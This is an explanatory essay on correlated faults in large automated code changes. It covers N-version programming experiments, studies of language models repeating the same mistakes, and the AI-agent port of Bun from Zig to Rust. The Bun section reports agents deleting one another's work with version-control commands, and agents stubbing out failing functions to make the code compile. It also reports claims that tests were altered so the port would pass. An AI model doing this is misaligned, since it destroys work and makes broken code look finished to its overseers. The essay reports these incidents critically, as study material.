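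Reading a random sample of edits before they go in works well against a fault that makes 2% of them wrong. A reviewer who reads 100 has an 87% chance of seeing at least one wrong edit. If all 100 look right, the chance that the rule has this fault falls from 5% to about 0.7%. But a fault that affects 0.1% of sites will appear in a sample of 100 less than 10% of the time, and if all 100 look right, the chance that the rule has that fault falls only from 5% to about 4.5%. The reviewer would have to read about 3,000 edits to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

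### Between independence and a single rule

Many bulk changes lie between these cases. Fifty programmers who follow the same written instructions make their own slips, but an ambiguous sentence may mislead several of them. The following formula covers the whole range:

```
variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]
```

N is the number of edits, and p is the chance that a given edit is wrong. The correlation between edits, r, is 0 if a fault in one edit doesn't change the chance of a fault in another, and 1 if all the edits are right or wrong together. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

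The formula comes from counting each wrong edit as 1 and each correct one as 0, then finding the variance of the sum, which is the number of faults. Each edit contributes p(1 − p) to this variance, and together these contributions give the part before the brackets. Each edit also pairs with each of the N − 1 others, and each pairing adds r × p(1 − p). For 10,000 edits, there are almost 100 million of these pairing contributions, so even a tiny correlation can add more to the variance than the individual edits do.

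With p = 0.001, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation | Other faults to expect after finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (case A) | 3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 110 |
| 0.019 (case B) | 44 | 199 |
| 1 | 316 | 9,999 |

In Case B, where a run has either no faults or 200, the correlation r is about 0.019. Researchers in many fields would treat a correlation that small as zero. Researchers have to measure r for edits that a language model makes from a prompt.

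When faults share a cause, making more edits does not average out the risk. With a million independent edits, the team should expect 1,000 faults, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the correlation r between faults in any two edits is 0.01, the expected number is the same, but the standard deviation is about 3,160, more than three times the expected number.

The formula gives the spread of the results but not the shape of their distribution. With r = 0.01, the rule may have a 9% chance of being wrong and break 110 sites when it is, so 91% of runs are flawless. Alternatively, each run may have its own error rate, usually very low but sometimes high. If those rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for this purpose, only about 63% of runs are flawless. Both versions have the same average and the same standard deviation of 32. A team therefore can't work out from p and r alone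 how often to expect a flawless run.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One possible safeguard is to have a second person write the rule without seeing the first version, run both versions, and examine every site where the results differ. If the two versions failed independently, each at 0.1% of sites, both would be wrong at one site in a million.

Engineers have long applied the same idea to whole programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

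The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In it, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked in Pascal from one specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

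Each student received 15 examples with correct answers for debugging. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every program. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a 28th program they trusted. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed or if it crashed.

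Six of the programs never failed, and the worst passed 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight failed.

Even if the programs failed independently, two or more would sometimes fail on the same input. To calculate how often, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to find the chance that none fails on a given input and the chance that exactly one does, then subtracted both from 1. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this comes to about 127 of the million inputs. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

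A single pair of programs shows the dependence more clearly. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and Program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, their separate failure rates would not lead us to expect even one shared failure.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but rounding made it false in borderline cases. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The researchers attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification.

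They limited their conclusion to the program they had tested. They claimed only that an N-version system might be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assumed independent failures, not that N-version programming was useless.

### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first paper on the experiment.

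Avizienis thought that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Mark Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance tests, which only checked that a program was fit for the experiment. On average, the students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. Knight and Leveson agreed that life-critical software would need more thorough procedures, but saw no evidence that these would remove the shared faults in particular.

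The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA study with six programs. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Its programmers also had less room to differ, because the 64-page specification prescribed which algorithms to use.

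The reply is convincing on these points. A group led by NASA's Dave Eckhardt later tested 20 programs from four universities. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics, and reported its results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the group reached the same conclusion about independence, although the development method was close to the one UCLA recommended.

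Joseph also argued, more relevantly for rewriting tools, that a system with several versions gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson had counted any failure by a majority, even when the errors differed. They replied that a flight-control system with no agreed answer has also failed. But a team comparing two sets of edits can stop and examine a disagreement, so it can still find the problem when two rules are wrong in different ways.

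The reply also reports that single programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while voting groups of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) likewise found that programs written by AI agents failed on the same inputs, and that voting still reduced failures.

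### Why separate work fails together

The students did not copy from one another, so their programs must have failed together for some other reason. A year before the experiment appeared in a journal, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that if some inputs are harder than others, that is enough to make separately written programs fail together.

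They illustrated the idea with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails 25% of the time. The true figure is 26%, the average of 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6, because the same condition affects both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

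For programs, imagine everyone who might write one to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of their programs that fail on it. This proportion measures how hard the input is. Now pick two programs at random:

1. The chance that the first one fails on x is θ(x), and the same is true of the second.
2. The choices are independent, so the chance that both fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x).
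3. To get the chance that both fail on a random input, average this square over all the inputs, giving more weight to common inputs.

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. If p is the average of θ(x), then:

```
chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ
```

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just p². The variance added to p² cannot be negative, so two programs picked in this way fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two figures are equal only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Making the programs better on average does not change this, because a low failure rate can still vary greatly from input to input.

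Case B shows what the formula means for a rewriting rule. Suppose that the 200 sites at risk all contain the same unusual construction and that one rule writer in 20 overlooks it. For those sites θ is 0.05, and for the other 9,800 it is zero. If two people write the rule separately, there are three possible results:

| What happens | Chance | What a comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neither overlooks the construction | 90.25% | No differences, and no faults |
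| One overlooks it | 9.5% | 200 differences |
| Both overlook it | 0.25% | No differences, but 200 faults |

The average number of sites at which both are wrong is 0.25% of 200, or 0.5. The usual calculation, which assumes independence, gives 0.01, which is too low by a factor of 50. Still, the second rule cuts the risk of an undetected fault from one in 20 to one in 400, so it is well worth having if it is only a few lines long.

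Comparing independently written rules helps less as the code construction gets harder. If half of all rule writers overlook a construction, two writers will both overlook it a quarter of the time. If 60% overlook it, the majority of three rules will be wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than relying on one rule, and larger groups will be wrong even more often. Bugs shared by Eclipse, IntelliJ and NetBeans suggest that some cases in Java are hard for almost everyone.

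Faults with a shared cause can be expensive in systems that must hardly ever fail, because those systems then need more versions of the program. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000 and asked how many versions a voting system would need to fail less than once in a billion. They calculated five if the versions failed independently, and 17 if a few inputs were much harder than the rest. The 17 is only an illustration, because they had no data on how difficulty really varies. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that has to be so reliable.

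The formula describes an average over many possible pairs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, and comparing them then reveals every fault. Comparing compilers can be productive. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years running randomly generated programs through C compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Disagreement between two compilers proves that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, since they could have made the same mistake.

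Writing a second version also takes time that the team could spend on the first. According to the survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), Les Hatton described the choice in 1997 as one between several ordinary versions and a single very reliable one. For a rewriting rule, compiling the code or replaying recorded requests may be a better use of the time, because these checks are less likely than a second rule to miss the cases that rule writers find difficult.

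## Whether language models repeat their mistakes from edit to edit

A language model that edits thousands of files from one prompt repeats its mistakes less consistently than a rewriting rule does, but more often than a group of people, who mostly make separate mistakes. How often it repeats them matters because even a weak correlation between edits makes the number of faults in a large change very hard to predict.

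### One prompt, 3,000 edits

Suppose that a team wants to replace Python's `datetime.utcnow()`, which Python's developers advise against using. The function returns the current time in UTC, the world's standard time, without recording a time zone. A model might replace it in either of these ways:

```python
created = datetime.utcnow()                                  # before
created = datetime.now(timezone.utc)                         # with a time zone
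created = datetime.now(timezone.utc).replace(tzinfo=None)    # without one
```

The second line follows the usual advice, but it attaches a time zone to the result. If the program compares that result with an old database timestamp that has no time zone, `<` stops the program with an error and `==` is always false. The third line removes the time zone, so the program behaves as before.

The team sends the model one request per file, 3,000 in all. Every request uses the same model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output. The instructions and examples in the prompt are the same too, so an example that keeps the time zone will push all 3,000 edits toward keeping it. The model also lacks the same information each time. If nothing in the files shows how the database stores times, the model cannot account for it in any of them.

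The code around each site varies, and a comment such as "no time zone, matches the orders table" may lead the model to choose the third line in one file. The choice also varies by chance, because a model generates text in small pieces and normally picks each piece at random from several candidates, favoring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones.

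If a model wrongly keeps the time zone in `orders.py`, three questions are easily confused: whether it will make the same mistake in `invoices.py`, whether it would do so again if the team repeated the request for `orders.py`, and whether another company's model would do the same. The answers can differ. For example, a comment might cause the model to remove the time zone in `orders.py` on every attempt but keep it in `invoices.py` on every attempt, so its edits would be repeatable but inconsistent from file to file.

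### Different models with the same wrong answer

Researchers have the most data on whether different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It looks only at questions that both models got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions because both are right.

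| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement if both guessed | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than they would by guessing, because exam writers choose wrong answers that look plausible. But the differences between pairs of models are informative. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs in which both models were accurate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), reports a question with ten options on which all 37 models chose the same wrong one.

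Code can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer can, so invented package names are a closer comparison. Programs often download other people's code in packages, and models sometimes name a package that does not exist. Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented names. Of these names, 81% came from only one model.

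Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sent prompts from the same collection to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. On average, two models shared about 22% of the names that either invented. Coming from the same company made no visible difference. The two Claude models overlapped by less than 18%, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped by 34%.

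All five models invented the same 104 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's results. These make up less than 5% of the names but 2,699 of the 6,363 invented references, or 42%. Two models may therefore have quite different lists of mistakes and still share many of the most frequent ones. Churilov suggests that the models overlap partly because many companies train on the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name.

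Different models can also make the same mistakes in a program's logic. Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code. They used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests, and 27 of those had no failures on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

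The task includes checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The most common mistake, found in many of the faulty programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit.

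Using another agent or programming language was not a reliable remedy. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs had failed at least once, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The choice of agent still mattered, since none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. But Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, so a second run might give a different ranking.

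The best evidence that a second program helps despite shared failures comes from Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They had 14 models write programs for three old contest problems and compared them with thousands of programs that people had submitted before language models were in common use. They paired the programs and counted an input as a failure only if both programs in a pair failed on it. For one problem, with programs that failed on one input in 10,000 on average, pairing reduced failures by these factors:

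| Pair | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 times |
| Two model programs | 3,345 times |
| One human and one model program | 6,342 times |

Almeida and colleagues warn that such large factors should be treated with caution, because only a few kinds of fault may remain among the best programs. The models also did not always do better than people. On another problem, more than a fifth of the commercial models' programs failed on each of 98 of the 99 test inputs, while human programs failed that often on only four inputs. The researchers suggest that the models may have missed a detail of the required output format. If so, one misread instruction caused failures on almost every input, much as a wrong rule would.

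### Asking the same model again

To find out whether invented names were random slips, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already produced one and sent each prompt ten times. They used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. The table compares how often the original name came back with the result to expect if every name had an even chance of returning each time:

| Times the name came back | Actual share of names | With an even chance each time |
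|---|---|---|
| All ten | 43% | 0.1% |
| Two to nine | 15% | 98.8% |
| Once | 3% | 1.0% |
| Never | 39% | 0.1% |

Most of the names either recurred very consistently or appeared only once. Repeating a request would probably reveal a one-off mistake, because the second answer would differ from the first. But if the model repeated its mistake, the answers would match, and a team that took the match as confirmation would become more confident in the wrong answer.

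These four models are now old. Churilov tested five newer ones, and invented names still made up 3.6% to 5.0% of all package references, which is common enough to matter. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, however, so the results do not show whether the 43% has changed.

Removing randomness from text generation prevents only a minority of invented package names, at least in small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including very small ones such as DeepSeek-1.3b. With ordinary random sampling, 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. This fell to 19.3% when the models always chose the most likely next piece of text.

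Whole programs show a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 contest problems to 12 models. These included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, but none of the largest models. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then checked whether the remaining faulty ones failed on the same inputs.

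The score for each pair of programs is the number of standard deviations between their shared failures and the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, they should share 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 failures on average by chance. With ten tests, the highest possible score is 3, which two programs get if they fail exactly the same tests. The average score was 2.04 with about ten ordinary tests per problem.

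On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39. Part of the rise comes from having about twice as many edge-case tests, since the maximum score grows with the number of tests. But the gap in average score between programs from the same model and the rest also widened, from 0.36 to 0.78. This is the more worrying result because bulk edits most often go wrong at unusual sites.

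Nogueira and colleagues also let groups of three programs vote. Groups from a single model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from at least two models achieved 44%. Changing the style of the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. A team that rewords its prompt and gets the same edit has learned little about whether the edit is right. Adding a weaker model did not always help either. The most reliable pair of models produced fully correct results 97% of the time, but GPT-OSS, one of the two, did so 98% of the time alone.

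The same mistake can also produce different symptoms. For one problem about the arrangement of values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them made the same mistake of using totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. Someone who grouped these programs by failing test would have looked for many separate bugs.

A model can repeat a mistake when asked to fix its own code. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) describes a bug that remained after five repair attempts, even though the model received the same failing test each time. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026) found that in 1.10% of cases, models brought back a bug they had fixed earlier in the conversation.

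### Similar sites in one bulk edit

In these experiments, models did different tasks or repeated the same task several times. A bulk edit makes one change in many slightly different places, and none of the experiments measured how strongly faults correlate across those places. Some of the results still give a rough idea of what to expect.

Churilov's data show that a model repeats mistakes across different prompts. About 935 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers contained an invented package name, but only 605 different names appeared, so at least 330 answers must have repeated a name the model had invented for another prompt. The requests in a bulk edit are much more alike than these programming questions were, so repeated mistakes should be more common there.

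Failure rates also depend on the kind of site. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 prompts with traps, many of which asked for code that used something nonexistent. The models went along with the request 94% of the time when the nonexistent item was a JavaScript package and 33% of the time when it was part of a Java library. A model that fails at one such JavaScript site will therefore probably fail at the next, even if the package name is different. All 17 models failed on 11 of the prompts, and none failed on 10 others.

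Broad categories of mistake also recur. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 compilation errors and crashes in code from seven models and repeatedly found missing boundary checks and weak input handling. This is weaker evidence of a shared fault, since two programs can lack a boundary check for unrelated reasons. The study also leaves out code that runs but gives a wrong result, which is more dangerous in a bulk edit.

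Some repeated mistakes probably come from the training data. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, by having them complete code at places where programmers had once made mistakes. About 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. If a mistake is common in public code, a model could reproduce it in many places even if nothing in the prompt suggests it.

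A team can measure the correlation in its own change. Suppose that it picks 200 sites with the same old code, runs the prompt on them twice from scratch, and checks all 400 edits. Here are three possible results:

| Wrong in first run | Wrong in second run | Wrong in both | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2 | Random slips |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | The code around those 20 sites |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | The prompt, or information the model lacks |

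In the first row, chance would give 20 × 20 / 200 = 2 sites that are wrong both times, so comparing the two runs would reveal nearly all the faults. In the second row, the comparison would reveal none, though someone who read the 20 faulty sites might see what they have in common. The results in the third row look just like those of a wrong rule, and the team should correct the prompt before running it on anything else.

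### Tests written by the same model

If a model writes both an edit and its test, the same mistake can end up in both. In the `utcnow` example, a test might check that the new timestamp is no later than `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`. Both values have a time zone, so the test passes even though the comparison with the database still fails.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python problems. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest existing tests, and had the model write new tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written first, from the task description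 alone. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. The comparison keeps the model the same, so the drop from 25% to 14% shows the harm of seeing faulty code, not of using one model for both jobs. A different model might also be misled if it read the code first. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models given buggy code wrote many tests that treated the bug as correct. On average, only 2.98% of their tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one.

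*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that people still have to check the expected results in tests written by models. For a behaviour-preserving edit, differential testing avoids this problem because the old code supplies the expected results. But if the model chooses the inputs, it may leave out the same case that it overlooked while editing.

### Reviews by the same model or a different one

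A model does not always miss its own mistakes. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented package names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. The table shows the models' recall, a measure of how many names they classified correctly:

| Model | Names from other models | Names from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 82% |
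| DeepSeek 6.7B | 80% | 78% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 66% | 60% |

Three of the models did slightly worse on package names they had generated themselves, and one did slightly better. So a model can invent a package while writing code and then correctly reject it when asked about the name directly. This makes a review by the same model more useful than the results on testing suggest. But the models were told which name to check, whereas a reviewer of a bulk edit has to notice the suspicious part first.

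When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked wrong answers as correct if they matched its own. Graders therefore overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A model that graded itself this way would always get full marks. A reviewer from another company avoids part of the problem but still approves the mistakes that both models make.

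The high detection rates for refactoring bugs described earlier come from models checking edits they had not made, so they may not apply to a model checking its own. In the experiments on whole programs, mixed groups gained more from voting than groups from a single model, which favours using a different model as the checker. The pairs of human and model programs suggest that, for a bulk edit, a team could write a simple rule for the ordinary sites and compare its output with the model's. A person writing a rule and a model editing from a prompt seem less likely than two models to overlook the same cases.

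### Consistent mistakes without a rule

A model may keep the time zone at 2,900 of the 3,000 `utcnow` sites, as consistently as if it were following a rule. But the prompt only asked it to replace an old function and didn't mention time zones, so the team can't find a faulty line as it could in a rule. The team can see what the model usually did, but it cannot be sure why or which sites are exceptions.

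The exceptions can themselves be harmful. If the program had no old timestamps, either keeping the time zone everywhere or removing it everywhere would have worked. When some edits keep it and others remove it, the program fails when it compares a timestamp from one file that has a time zone with one from another file that doesn't. Each edit is reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who looked at only one of the files would find nothing wrong. A deterministic rule that treated all the sites alike could not have caused this fault.

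Such mixtures are to be expected because the same prompt can produce structurally different programs on separate runs, as *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) notes. Keeping all the edits in one long conversation may not prevent them. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* gives an example of a model contradicting itself about the same unchanged code within a few turns.

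Grouping the edits helps here, as it does for a rule, but the team should group them by the old code and then count the different replacements:

| Replacement for `datetime.utcnow()` | Sites |
|---|---|
| `datetime.now(timezone.utc)` | 2,900 |
| `datetime.now(timezone.utc).replace(tzinfo=None)` | 97 |
| `datetime.now()` | 3 |

The three edits in the last row are wrong wherever the computer's clock is not set to UTC, because `datetime.now()` returns local time. The more common form can also be the faulty one, as in this program, where the 2,900 edits are wrong and the 97 are right. Only someone who knows how the database stores times can tell. Once that person has chosen the correct form, an ordinary rewriting tool can convert all the sites to it using a readable rule.

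## Large rewrites done by language models

A team doing a large rewrite usually writes down how the model should handle each kind of code and gives every run the same instructions. These instructions partly serve as a rewriting rule, so a mistake in them can spread in much the same way. The best-documented example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its developers used a language model to translate its code from the programming language Zig to Rust.

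### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, led the rewrite. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks came from mistakes in freeing memory, which Zig programmers do by hand. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so he has reasons to present the project favourably.

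Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 AI agents at a time. Each workflow was a loop in which agents worked through a list of tasks. For a typical task, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied their corrections. At Anthropic's normal prices, the work before the merge would have cost about $165,000.

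The agents shared two documents. `PORTING.md` was a guide to translating Zig into Rust, which Claude wrote after discussing it with Sumner for about three hours. `LIFETIMES.tsv` listed the fields that hold memory addresses and the Rust type to use for each, so that agents didn't have to choose the types separately. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on the rest.

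The first repeated mistakes came from instructions that were too loose. About two minutes into the full run, agents working in the same folder began to use version control commands that hid or deleted one another's work. Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked the agents to make the code compile, they did it by replacing functions that had errors with empty stubs, and they wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours the agents had stopped doing this.

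He noticed these problems by reading the agents' output, and he corrected the instructions rather than the individual files. This was practical because the agents still had to go over all the code several more times. Stubs were also easy to find because they contained no working code.

### The assertion rule

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust version. He writes that the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, such as this assertion, a check that should always succeed. It appears here in shortened form:

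```
// Zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file, false) == refresh_index);

// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(&file, false)? == refresh_index);
```

The line checks a number, but it also adds a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a programmer edits it. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates what is in the parentheses. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, and the compiler leaves it and everything inside it out of release builds. Release builds therefore never added the file to the list, which broke live updates in some projects, although debug builds worked correctly.

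The mistake probably came from the guide. A GitHub user analysed the port and published a copy of the guide: michaellady (2026), in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*. The analysis is itself partly the work of AI agents, and a later revision corrected a significant error in it, so its conclusions need some caution. The guide, however, contains this row:

| Zig pattern | Rust pattern |
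|---|---|
| `bun.assert(x)` | `debug_assert!(x)` |

The row is correct if `x` only compares values, as it does in most assertions, but it omits the precondition that evaluating `x` must not change anything. Rust's `assert!` macro, which stays in release builds, would have been slower but safe.

An ordinary rewriting tool with the same rule would have made the same mistake. A model could have noticed that this assertion was needed, but the faulty line got through. Part of the reviewers' job was to check that the code followed the guide, and this line followed it exactly.

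Sumner describes one broken site but does not say how many other assertions contained code that the program needed to run. A programmer could look for them by searching for `debug_assert!` and checking for function calls inside it, though most of the results would be harmless.

### References that promised too much

Another rule in the guide caused faults at many more sites. A Zig function can change an object through a pointer, written `*T`. The guide's usual translation was `&mut T`, which also lets a Rust function change the object. But `&mut` requires that no other code touch the object while the reference is in use, and the compiler relies on this requirement to produce faster programs.

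Bun often breaks the promise, because it runs JavaScript code that can call Bun again and change the same object. This is a simplified version of one affected function:

```rust
fn wait_for(&mut self, done: &mut bool) {
    while !*done {
        self.tick();    // runs JavaScript, which may set done to true
    }
}
```

The compiler assumed that `tick` could not change `done`, so the compiled program checked `done` only once. If `done` was false, the loop never ended.

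The guide's warning about this difference between the languages was in a section on global variables. Its rules elsewhere called for `&mut` in function parameters and in most methods that JavaScript could call. An agent that followed those rules would write the dangerous form without ignoring any instruction that obviously applied.

The team discovered the problem in a method called `cork` and then had agents search for other places with the same pattern. They checked the remaining candidates by reading the compiled machine code:

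| Result of the search | Sites |
|---|---|
| Matched the suspicious pattern | 277 |
| Still suspicious after review by agents | 73 |
| Compiled program was wrong | 23 |
| Compiled program was right, but only by luck | 46 |
| Could not be checked, because the code was for Windows | 4 |

The 46 sites also broke the promise, so a new compiler version or a small edit nearby could have turned any of them into a bug. Ordinary tests would have been unlikely to find them because the program still behaved correctly.

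The developers repaired faulty sites individually, but they also addressed the model's repeated mistake by changing a program that generates the code connecting JavaScript to Bun's methods. By default, the program now passes a kind of reference without the promise. Because the program is deterministic, this one correction changed the connecting code for every class that had not opted out.

Some of the faulty methods did not use that connecting code. Two days after the merge, michaellady found that one of them, `handle_reading`, still had the fault, although the developers had repaired three similar methods in the same file. The search had found `handle_reading`, which was on the list of 23 confirmed sites, but the developers missed it during the repair.

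### Rules that clashed

Zig programmers write `catch unreachable` after a call when they are sure it cannot fail. The guide's Rust translation was `.expect("unreachable")`, which stops the program if the call does fail. This is sensible on its own, but the port also turned a text-conversion function that could never fail in Zig into one that could. As a result, about ten calls that handled Windows file paths could crash or hide an error.

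This resembles the trouble with 2to3's fixers, where one reasonable edit made it possible for another to go wrong. The copies are easy to find, but it is hard to tell which ones are harmful. According to michaellady, the merged code contained `.expect("unreachable")` in 672 places, and it is unclear how many of those calls can fail.

The guide also had contradictory rules for `TaggedPointerUnion`, a Zig type that packs a memory address and a label into eight bytes. Under one rule, agents had to store the two parts separately and never pack them, because the extra eight bytes didn't matter. Under another, a few rows later, they always had to keep the packed form, because its size did matter. Both rules remained in the guide even though Sumner had used reviewer agents to look for conflicting suggestions. A rewriting tool would normally handle such a conflict the same way each time, for example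 by using whichever rule came first, but two agents reading the same guide could easily choose differently.

Other regressions seem to have been isolated slips. Bun keeps long file names in blocks of memory, and the Zig version gave each block room for 2,048 names. An agent temporarily set this to 64 and left a comment that a later phase would replace the value, but nobody did. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. Bun then crashed because of an old mistake in the Zig code that the agents had copied. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, criticises the quality of Bun's original code. Kelley created Zig and has an interest in defending it, but this crash shows that a faithful port can preserve old bugs.

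### Tests and users

Bun's tests were a great help because they were in TypeScript and could run on both versions. On Linux they made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once the tests passed on all platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, some critics complained that developers had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. At least one such change has a good explanation. The test expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully. Shortly before the merge, the developers reverted some changes to existing tests, which suggests that not all the changes were as easy to justify.

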